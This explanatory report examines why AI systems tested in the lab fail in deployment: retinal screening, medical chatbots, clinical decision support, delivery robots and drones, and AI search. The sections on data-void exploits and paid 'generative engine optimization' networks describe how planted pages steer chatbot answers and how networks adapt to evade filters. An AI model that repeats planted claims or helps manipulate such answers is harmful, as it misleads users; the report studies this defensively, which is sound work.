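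The developers had trained the model on high-resolution images, but the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Patients then had to come back, which is hard for people who cannot easily take another day off work. Each picture also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over a weak internet connection, so the clinics could screen fewer people.

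A screening system is right to refuse blurred pictures, since a guess could miss the disease, but refusing them also removes the hardest cases from the accuracy calculation. Accuracy on the remaining pictures can then be excellent while the service as a whole gets worse, so a clinic manager would need to know both the accuracy and the share of images rejected. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, the system was 94.7 percent accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight, and specialists re-read every image as a safeguard. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that between 8 and 39 percent of images in Thailand were rejected.

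The researchers responded by changing the procedure for using the model. The original protocol had sent all patients with unreadable images to an ophthalmologist. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's records instead, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey. Google says the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings around the world.

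### Different users

A chatbot that gives the public medical advice depends on its users to describe their symptoms. In a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, nearly 1,300 people each received a medical scenario written by doctors and had to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mainly Google.

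When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified the right condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that these people did no better than the control group and chose the right course of action less than half the time.

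About half the failures seemed to start with what users typed. One participant mentioned severe stomach pain but not its location or frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion when the correct answer was gallstones. Two others shared a different scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who described the headache as sudden and the worst ever got advice to go to the emergency room, while the other got advice to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers.

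The models were also at fault. They often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Even when given the full scenario, the models had trouble judging how urgently someone needed care.

Doctors ask patients for details they leave out, such as where the pain is. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A test that supplies a complete scenario gives the model these details, so it doesn't measure whether the model would ask for them.

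The Oxford result may not apply to people who consult chatbots today, for two reasons. The participants were not ill, and people may describe their own pain differently from pain they have read about. The models were also old. OpenAI told reporters that it had retired its model used in the study and that its newer models asked follow-up questions about six times as often. Asking more questions addresses one of the main causes of failure, but only another trial with members of the public could show how much it helps.

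Two trials used chatbots that gather information more actively. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 Americans preparing for a medical appointment and found greater benefit when the chatbot followed a structured sequence of steps. Participants' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports high satisfaction among 100 patients who described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system before an urgent care visit, but it had no comparison group. Patients in both studies went on to see a professional, which is much safer than having to decide for themselves, as people did in the Oxford trial.

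### An error checker in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, is a more encouraging example. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can still ignore it.

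*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after active coaching began |
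|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, diagnosis and treatment improved slightly with the tool, but chance could have explained the difference. Clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then recruited respected clinicians to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. After coaching began, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

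The physicians judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better documentation. The physicians agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The median visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. On follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

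In a larger test of patient outcomes in 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 Penda clinicians and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the estimate slightly favoured the tool. It was still compatible with no effect, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

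Experts again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool. The trial makes a large short-term benefit to patients unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Treatment rarely failed in either group, and Penda's standards were already high, so there was little room for improvement. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts the experts reviewed. It therefore tested a different combination of model and staff support from the one Korom and colleagues studied.

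### Silent trials and what they miss

Hospitals can measure some of these effects before a system influences anyone's care. In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial, the system runs on live cases in the place where it will be used, but staff don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* places this stage between laboratory development and formal clinical evaluation. A silent trial can reveal the local patient mix and error rates, and the number of alerts that nurses would have to handle.

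Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors, also keeps the alerts from distorting the measurement of its accuracy. The definition of sepsis used by Wong, Currey and colleagues requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the model then appears to have predicted a case that met the definition partly because of the alert. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

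Silent trials can be ethically troubling because they withhold alerts that might help patients. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians in the 2025 comparison group, and one of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died. The tool had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Nobody knows whether seeing them would have saved the patient. Anyone planning a silent trial should decide beforehand whether someone will check the most serious alerts, and how quickly.

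Hospitals often skip local testing, and those that run silent trials do so in very different ways. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review that found no clear guidelines for silent trials. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies a major gap in local evidence of medical AI's performance, fairness and safety.

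A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to a system, because they never see its output. In Thailand, such a trial could have shown how many photographs were unreadable, but not how many patients would fail to return for another. Staff at Penda tested AI Consult extensively before launch, but did not discover that its responses were arriving too late until they went to the clinics and watched their colleagues use it.

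## Delivery robots and drones outside the conditions they were built for

The assumption that a system will be used in conditions like those it was tested in matters at least as much for delivery robots and drones as for medical software. Nurses in Thailand could send an unreadable photograph to a specialist and wait for the answer, but a delivery robot that meets something unfamiliar has a second or two to respond, and whatever it does in that time, including nothing, affects the people around it. The evidence is thinner for robots and drones, however. Hospitals keep records on every patient, whereas the public learns of most robot failures from a bystander's video, a company statement or, for aircraft, a federal investigation.

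### From sensors to motors

A sidewalk robot repeats the same cycle many times a second. Its cameras and lidar collect images and distances. Software estimates the robot's position, usually by comparing those readings with a stored map, then detects and labels nearby objects (a kerb, a dog, a person walking). It predicts where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path that avoids those places, and a controller turns the path into commands for the wheels and brakes. A simpler check runs at the same time and stops the robot if anything comes too close, whatever path the planner has chosen.

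Errors pass down this chain. If the sensors miss a wall, the planner's input shows empty pavement, and the planner can steer the robot into the wall even though it is working correctly.

Companies divide the work between software and people differently. According to Sherwood News, Serve Robotics estimates that its robots can handle over 80 percent of their surroundings alone, and remote staff step in at obstacles such as construction sites. Coco Robotics has people steer its robots remotely with Xbox controllers. The company told Government Technology that its robots reach only about 5 miles an hour, so stopping in time is fairly easy once an obstacle is detected.

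A delivery drone does more of its planning before it leaves. Amazon's MK30, which weighs about 80 pounds (36 kilograms), takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises like an aeroplane at about 67 miles an hour. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), it descends over the customer's yard, drops the package from about 13 feet, climbs and follows a predefined route home. Amazon says the drone uses its cameras to check for other aircraft while cruising and, during the descent, for obstacles that satellite pictures may not show, such as trampolines and clotheslines. In an earlier account of the programme, Amazon acknowledged that wires are among the hardest things to detect at low altitude.

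A drone in trouble can't stop where it is and wait for help, so it falls back on what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing. After a sudden high wind, a mobile network outage or several failures at once, the drone switches to vertical flight, scans the ground and comes down slowly in a clear spot.

### Knowing when conditions have changed

A sidewalk robot's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in, might specify certain districts, a top speed, a minimum level of light and a maximum depth of snow. Testers can then check the robot under each condition, and the operator can keep it off the streets when the snow is too deep. But the list covers only conditions that somebody thought of, and it protects people only if the robot or its operator can detect when one of them is no longer met.

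A robot can easily detect conditions such as its speed, the time and usually its location. Conditions that depend on what something means to people are harder to detect. In 2022 a Serve robot drove through a crime scene that police had taped off, according to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics*. The pavement there was presumably as easy to drive on as any other, but the tape meant that the robot should stay out.

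In Los Angeles, another Serve robot froze in front of a pet baby goat, which its training data had not covered. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's co-founder told the story at a conference as an example of the "long tail", the many situations that are each very rare but that a large fleet will keep encountering. This was a relatively safe failure because the robot stopped when it detected something in its way that it could not interpret. Serve's robots can also ask a human supervisor for guidance when a scene is ambiguous.

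That safeguard works only if the software detects the ambiguity. The hardest conditions to detect are those that also disable the sensors, because the machine then gets a clear but wrong reading.

### Three sensors and a sheet of glass

At about four in the afternoon on 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town district. Nobody was injured. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, compared the robot's design to slices of Swiss cheese. Each sensor has holes, but when one fails, the others usually catch the failure. This time all three sensor systems missed the glass, according to a company statement quoted in Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026).

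Cameras and lidar can miss clean glass because it lets most light through. A camera records the street behind the glass, and much of a lidar pulse passes through or reflects away at an angle instead of returning to the sensor. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, said that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can wash it clear again. He suspected that the light that day contributed to the crash, but said this was a guess. Serve had been operating in Chicago since September, so its robots had presumably passed many clean shelters before the winter.

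According to Popular Science, which dates the crash a day later, video shows that the robot was almost halfway past the shelter before it veered. The robot's failure to detect the glass explains why it didn't stop, but not why it veered.

Serve's design would protect well against missed obstacles if the sensors failed for unrelated reasons. If each of three sensors independently missed one obstacle in 100, all three would miss the same obstacle only one time in a million (0.01³).

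Now suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is clean glass, which all three sensors always miss, and that each sensor misses 0.9 percent of everything else. Tested alone, each sensor still misses about one obstacle in 100, exactly as before. But the chance that all three miss is now:

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

That is one in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent, and the glass accounts for almost all of it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

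| Arrangement (invented figures) | Obstacles that every sensor misses |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 |
| Three sensors, unrelated misses | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three sensors, none of which detects glass | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four sensors, none of which detects glass | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three sensors that never detect glass, plus one of another kind that misses 1 obstacle in 20 | 1 in 20,000 |

The added sensor in the last row is five times less reliable than the others, but it makes the robot 20 times safer because it fails for different reasons. Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor on this principle, since sound does not pass through glass as light does. A developer who scores each sensor separately can't tell the second row from the third, and so has to count how often all the sensors miss the same thing.

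Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco robot broke a shelter in another part of the city. Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to go through the shelter to avoid a post. He denied that this was a sensor malfunction. But the operator presumably watched the street through the robot's own cameras, and so was not a fully independent check on them.

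Serve updated its software to interpret glass better and said it was changing its next generation of hardware. It also began slowing its robots near bus shelters, which makes a collision less forceful but doesn't rule one out. Slowing may be the most dependable of the three changes, because the robots can use a map to locate shelters even when their sensors can't detect the glass.

### A wrong prediction in West Hollywood

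In September 2025 Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter along a sidewalk in West Hollywood when a Serve robot repeatedly swerved into his path. It then braked suddenly, and he ran into it. Serve's explanation supports Chaney's account of how the robot moved, although some people who watched the video online accused him of staging the collision. The company said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way to them had "instead caused the robot to impede their way".

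The robot had detected a person, so the error came at a later stage than in Chicago. Predicting how people will move is difficult partly because they are making predictions too. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both step to the other. If the robot predicted that Chaney would pass on the left and moved right to make room, but Chaney had already started to go right, each correction would have blocked the way again. Serve did not describe the error in that much detail, so this is only one plausible mechanism, but it fits Chaney's complaint that the robot blocked every move.

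Serve says it designs and tests its robots to navigate safely around wheelchairs and similar devices. Such a test could still miss this problem, in which the robot and rider keep dodging in response to each other, because a cautious test rider might hold a steady course past the robot. Scooters also accelerate faster than people on foot and can't move sideways, so software trained mostly on walkers would probably predict their movements less well.

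The robot's final stop was by design. Serve described it as the "fail-safe state" the robot enters when it senses a pedestrian very close by. Stopping protects someone standing in front of the robot, but Chaney was accelerating to get around it, so the abrupt halt made it an obstacle. Chaney said the scooter had not worked properly since.

### A software update and two missing switches

On the morning of 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first had dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when, still 217 feet up, it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second did the same from 183 feet. Both crashes appear in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation.

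The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates aviation accidents, found that the probable cause of one of the crashes was an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power (reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*). According to NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, and false lidar readings had led the software to register a landing.

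Bloomberg described a light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Both accounts attribute the failure to the altitude reading and the new software. That matters more for assurance than the weather, because the drone's earlier flights were little evidence of how it would behave after the update. To Amazon's credit, the fault appeared on a test range, where the falling drones hit nobody.

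Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the aircraft that push in when it touches the ground. One of three people familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only when two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading at 217 feet would not have confirmed a landing, because neither switch would have moved. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not determine why, but noted that engineers often remove parts to reduce cost and weight, and that the MK30, unlike the MK27, was never meant to land in customers' yards.

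Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that swapping one system for another would have prevented a past accident. It said it had found ways to replicate the missing sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed the design. The first objection has some merit, because switches can jam and nobody has flown an MK30 with squat switches to compare. But the glass calculation supports using a prong that moves only when it touches the ground, since rain and lidar updates cannot trigger it. Amazon also said it now combines several sensor inputs so that one errant lidar reading cannot cause an accident, which implies that one reading could have caused an accident before.

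Amazon continued customer deliveries until 17 January 2025, when it paused them to change the software. It told GeekWire that the Oregon crashes were not the primary reason. The company later cited dust around Phoenix. Amazon said it had expected the dust and designed for it, but customer flights showed that dust could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor. The FAA approved the changes in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

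### A crane that went up after the morning check

On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix. The NTSB published factual reports on both aircraft without giving a probable cause. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the agency's records, has the report on the first drone and a companion record with the times for the second.

| Time | Event |
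|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews normally made these scans twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up within about an hour of the first scan, so it could have stood in the drones' path for about four hours before the next one. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet and that the drones struck it at between 150 and 165 feet. Those estimates don't fit the flight data very well, but by any of them the drones had almost no margin.

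The batteries of both Amazon delivery drones that hit a crane in Tolleson caught fire, but the collisions injured nobody. Amazon's internal review found no issue with the drones or their technology, and the company promised to change its procedures, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests either a failure in the drones' autonomous systems or a gap in preflight planning.

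If Amazon is right, the MK30 could never avoid a crane at cruising height on its own, and only the people on the roof kept it within the conditions it could handle. That would be surprising, because Amazon had written that an earlier drone could identify a fixed object in its path, "like a chimney", and change course. A crane boom is harder to detect than a chimney because it is a thin lattice, and a drone flying at 67 miles an hour covers 150 feet in about a second and a half.

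The second collision is harder to excuse because the drone took the same route more than seven minutes after the first drone's flight data ended at 09:49. A rule that holds all departures when a drone on the route stops sending data would have saved the second drone, even if nobody knew about the crane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

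More frequent checks from a rooftop can catch cranes but are unlikely to help with cables. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's yard, then made a safe contingent landing. A year later, another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, and federal regulators opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*).

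### Keeping the machine away from trouble

After a failure of this kind, the quickest remedy is usually to narrow the operational design domain, because a company can stop sending its machines to a place immediately, while teaching them to cope with it may take months. Waymo narrowed its domain twice in 2026, with rather different results. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* covers both cases.

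In late April an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road. The system had detected that the water might be too deep to handle, but it responded by slowing down instead of stopping. Waymo removed roads with a high risk of flooding from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix.

Over five weeks that spring, Waymo cars also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times. The first case was in Phoenix in early April, when a taxi failed to obey a sign closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving, but in May its cars entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company expanded a software recall to more than 3,000 vehicles.

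The difference between water and roadworks probably explains much of this. Roads that flood tend to flood again, so a company can mark them on a map, and the car needs only to know where it is. Construction zones move from week to week, so a map of them soon goes out of date. Amazon had the same difficulty with the crane. Restricting where a machine may go works best against hazards that stay put. The machine must recognise other hazards itself, and the restriction was imposed because it had failed to do that.

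Restrictions also prevent some safe trips. In a hypothetical example, a road floods on five days a year. Closing it to driverless taxis permanently gives up 360 days of safe use to avoid those five. Closing it only when forecasters issue a flood warning might give up 30 days, but passengers' safety then depends on the warnings. Either way, the service is least available in heavy rain, when demand may be highest.

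Kashani argues that each trip by a delivery robot replaces one by car. If so, a rule that keeps robots off the streets would put those cars back on the road, where they also endanger pedestrians. The argument needs evidence that the orders would have gone by car, though, since some customers would have used a bicycle courier or cooked their own dinner. It is also a stronger argument against large restrictions than against small ones. Slowing down for a few metres beside a bus shelter adds only seconds to a delivery, and few customers seem likely to switch to a car because of it.

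### When stopping is the hazard

A machine built for a narrow range of conditions reaches its limits more often, and when it does, it usually stops. Stopping is nearly always safe in an empty car park. On a narrow sidewalk, most people on foot can squeeze past a stopped robot, but a wheelchair user may have no way past except over the kerb and into the traffic. A company that counts only collisions will not record these obstructions.

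Delivery robots and driverless taxis have also obstructed emergency services. Within days of Chaney's collision, somebody filmed a Serve robot blocking a Los Angeles fire truck on an active call. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stalled at dead traffic lights and blocked streets, delaying one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, and so many failures at once strain any system of human backup. The stopped cars may have hit nobody, but the delay could have harmed a patient, and collision records would not show it.

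A drone's equivalent of stopping is landing, and an emergency landing brings exposed propellers down to where people are. Such landings are also hard to test. In February 2025, Amazon staff put a cart in the delivery area of an MK30 drone and flew a second drone above it to see how the MK30 would handle a contingent landing. The flight ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

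Stopping is still a reasonable default, since a robot that carries on with unreliable sensors may hit someone. But designers can choose where it stops. A sidewalk robot could pull in beside a wall and leave room for a wheelchair to pass, and a driverless taxi could clear a junction before halting. Either way, the machine has to travel a few more metres using the same sensors and software that have just run into difficulty.

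## How attackers, sellers and publishers react to a deployed system

The third premise of the argument from testing to safety concerns people whose reactions to a system make it work less well than it did in testing. This excludes the workers who put up the crane in Tolleson, who were not reacting to Amazon's drones. Some people set out to manipulate a system, like the vitamin seller in the pharmacy example. Others are only looking after their own interests, like a homeowner who accepts a computer's high offer but would have refused a low one. A system can also reduce its own sources of data without anyone wanting that, for example if a news site loses its readers to AI summaries and then publishes less for the summaries to draw on.

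Developers find such reactions hard to test for, because hardly anybody bothers to react to a system that is not yet in use.

### Pages written for a machine

AI search systems take many of their facts from pages that anyone can publish. On a popular subject, most of the thousands of other pages will contradict a false one, but on an obscure subject the false page may be the only one, and a system that looks for the most relevant page will find it. In ordinary search, the reader would at least notice that the only result was an unfamiliar blog, but a fluent summary hides this.

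In 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within 24 hours, both Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claim as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A Business Insider reporter then tried to take first place with an article of her own and failed. Germain suspects that his claim had become stronger because other pages now repeated it, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

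*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted web pages turn up in chatbots' answers. The researchers invented 56 harmless claims on subjects with little or no web coverage, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page turned up in 31 percent of the answers, and in 42 percent when it was on a site that search engines could find more easily. Only about 27 percent of the answers that used or cited the page carried a warning. Sceptical questions did not help much, although the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

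The questions in this experiment already contained the invented term or claim. A real attacker would first have to get people to ask about it, perhaps by mentioning a miracle supplement in a parents' forum. The 31 percent also includes answers that reported the claim with a warning or only listed the page, so fewer than 31 percent would have misled a careful reader.

### A paid network in China

Companies already sell influence over what AI assistants recommend, under the name "generative engine optimization". They write articles that praise their clients and publish them on sites that the assistants retrieve pages from. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed one such service getting major assistants, within days, to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind.

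To measure one of these operations, Tang, Wang and colleagues (*GEOHunter*, 2026) ordered two articles about a made-up company from a vendor and noted which accounts published them. They found more accounts by searching for other clients that those accounts had promoted. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. On one platform, Bilibili, the typical account had nine followers, so its articles can hardly have been meant for followers. Most clients sold ordinary goods, but among the lesser-known clients, health products accounted for 17 percent of the articles and financial services for 14 percent.

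The researchers next asked nine Chinese and American assistants for recommendations in nine categories that the network was promoting. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the pages that the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2 percent if probable copies on other sites are included, and to 20 percent if every page that names the client is counted, including some genuine coverage. On the strictest count, Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest share, at 18 percent, compared with 2 percent for Google's AI Overviews. The shares are presumably much lower across everything people ask, because the network was trying to influence all the questions tested.

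The articles' effect on the answers is less clear. In a further 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52 percent of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68 percent of the time. The clients' rate seems high for little-known brands, but clients with more articles did not get more mentions, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named them without the articles. A bicycle brand provides more direct evidence. When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank makers of road bikes, two of its three answers described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. The network had been publishing that phrase for months, and 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

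### What the search companies do about it

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo checked later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating, and ChatGPT no longer repeated the claim either. But the prank had been in the news by then, so this is weak evidence that either company would catch a lie the press had not covered.

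In May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies to say explicitly that they cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes the change as a clarification that the existing rules already applied. Google uses automated systems and some human review to find offending sites, which may rank lower or be removed from the results. The rules also forbid publishing large numbers of pages that add nothing for readers, whether a person or a language model wrote them. The policy gives no figure for how much manipulation gets past Google's checks.

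The people this kind of defence targets also react to it, so it has the same weakness as the original test. The Chinese broadcast had used ranked lists as its example. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of the network's main Bilibili articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50 to 18 percent, while titles phrased as shoppers' questions became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. In September the bicycle campaign abruptly switched to other kinds of article, many of which warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing.

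Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the network was evading detection or its clients had asked for something different. Either way, a filter trained on the articles of 2025 would have missed many of those from late 2026. They recommend looking at how accounts behave together, because a network can disguise the wording of an article more easily than it can hide a group of accounts that all praise the same obscure brand within a day of one another.

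### How a buyer with accurate estimates can lose money

Zillow Offers, a house-buying service run by the American property website Zillow, failed without anyone trying to deceive its software. Starting in 2018, the service used computer estimates to make cash offers on houses, then resold them after light repairs. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it was closing the service. The company wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. It blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices and said it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for.

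House prices were unusually hard to predict in 2021. But a company that buys houses based on its own price estimates can lose money even if prices don't change and its estimates are right on average, because owners are more likely to accept the offers that are too high.

Suppose a company makes offers on 300 houses, each of which would sell for $300,000. It overestimates the value of 100 of them by $20,000, underestimates another 100 by the same amount, and gets the rest exactly right, so its average error is zero. It offers $10,000 less than its estimate to leave room for profit. Most owners have a fair idea of what their house is worth, so they are much more willing to accept the high offers.

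| Estimate | Offer | Owners who accept | Result per house | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | $270,000 | 10 of 100 | +$30,000 | +$300,000 |
| $300,000 | $290,000 | 30 of 100 | +$10,000 | +$300,000 |
| $320,000 | $310,000 | 80 of 100 | −$10,000 | −$800,000 |
| All houses | | 120 of 300 | | −$200,000 |

If the company had bought 120 houses at random, 40 from each row, it would have made $1.2 million. Instead it lost $200,000 before repairs. Its estimates were right on average for the houses it priced but about $11,700 too high for the houses it bought, an effect economists call adverse selection. That error was larger than the company's $10,000 margin.

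A test against past sales would not reveal the problem, because those records include houses whose owners would have refused the company's offer. The company could lower every offer to compensate, but that would change which owners accept, so it cannot work out the right discount from its old acceptance figures. It could find out by making real offers in one town and waiting to see what the houses sold for, but that takes months, and a company in a hurry might buy thousands more houses in the meantime.

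Zillow's explanation concentrated on forecasting, so it is hard to tell how much of its loss came from adverse selection and how much from the turn in the market. The two also make each other worse, because owners who notice falling prices before the software's estimates reflect them have even more reason to accept its offer.

### Predictions that change their own data

Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of such problems in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the data that the model will later meet. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on data from some fixed source. If θ stands for the model's settings and D for the distribution of cases, D stays the same whichever θ the developer picks. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model, so it becomes D(θ),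 and the quantity to minimise is:

performative risk of θ = average error of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it receives. An old test set was drawn from D under an earlier model, or with no model deployed, so it measures the wrong average.

Suppose a popular website publishes an estimate for every house on a street of identical houses, and buyers and sellers take it seriously. The average sale price is $150,000 plus half the published estimate. If the website first publishes $280,000, the houses sell for $290,000. It retrains its model on those sales and publishes $290,000, and the next houses sell for $295,000. The figures approach $300,000 and stay there, since an estimate of $300,000 produces sales at $300,000. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining it on the data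 it produces no longer changes it.

Each round of retraining halves the gap in this example because prices move by half as much as the estimate. If they moved by 1.2 times as much, the gap would grow by a fifth each round and the estimates would never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. How weak the response must be depends on how the developer measures errors.

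A stable model can still give bad answers. If an AI assistant recommended a mediocre phone so often that reviewers stopped covering any other, its answers would match what is on the web, partly because its earlier recommendations had changed what reviewers published.

In search, the data are the web's pages and the predictions are the answers. The fear is that AI answers reduce visits to websites, so publishers lose income or motivation and produce less, and later answers get worse because there is less good material to retrieve. Researchers have measured the loss of visits quite well, but have much less evidence about whether publishers then produce less and answers get worse.

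### Does AI search starve its own sources?

The best evidence on visits to publishers' sites comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which recruited 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. On searches that would trigger an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not, a reduction of 38 percent. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8 percent and reported a 34.5 percent increase in searches with no clicks.

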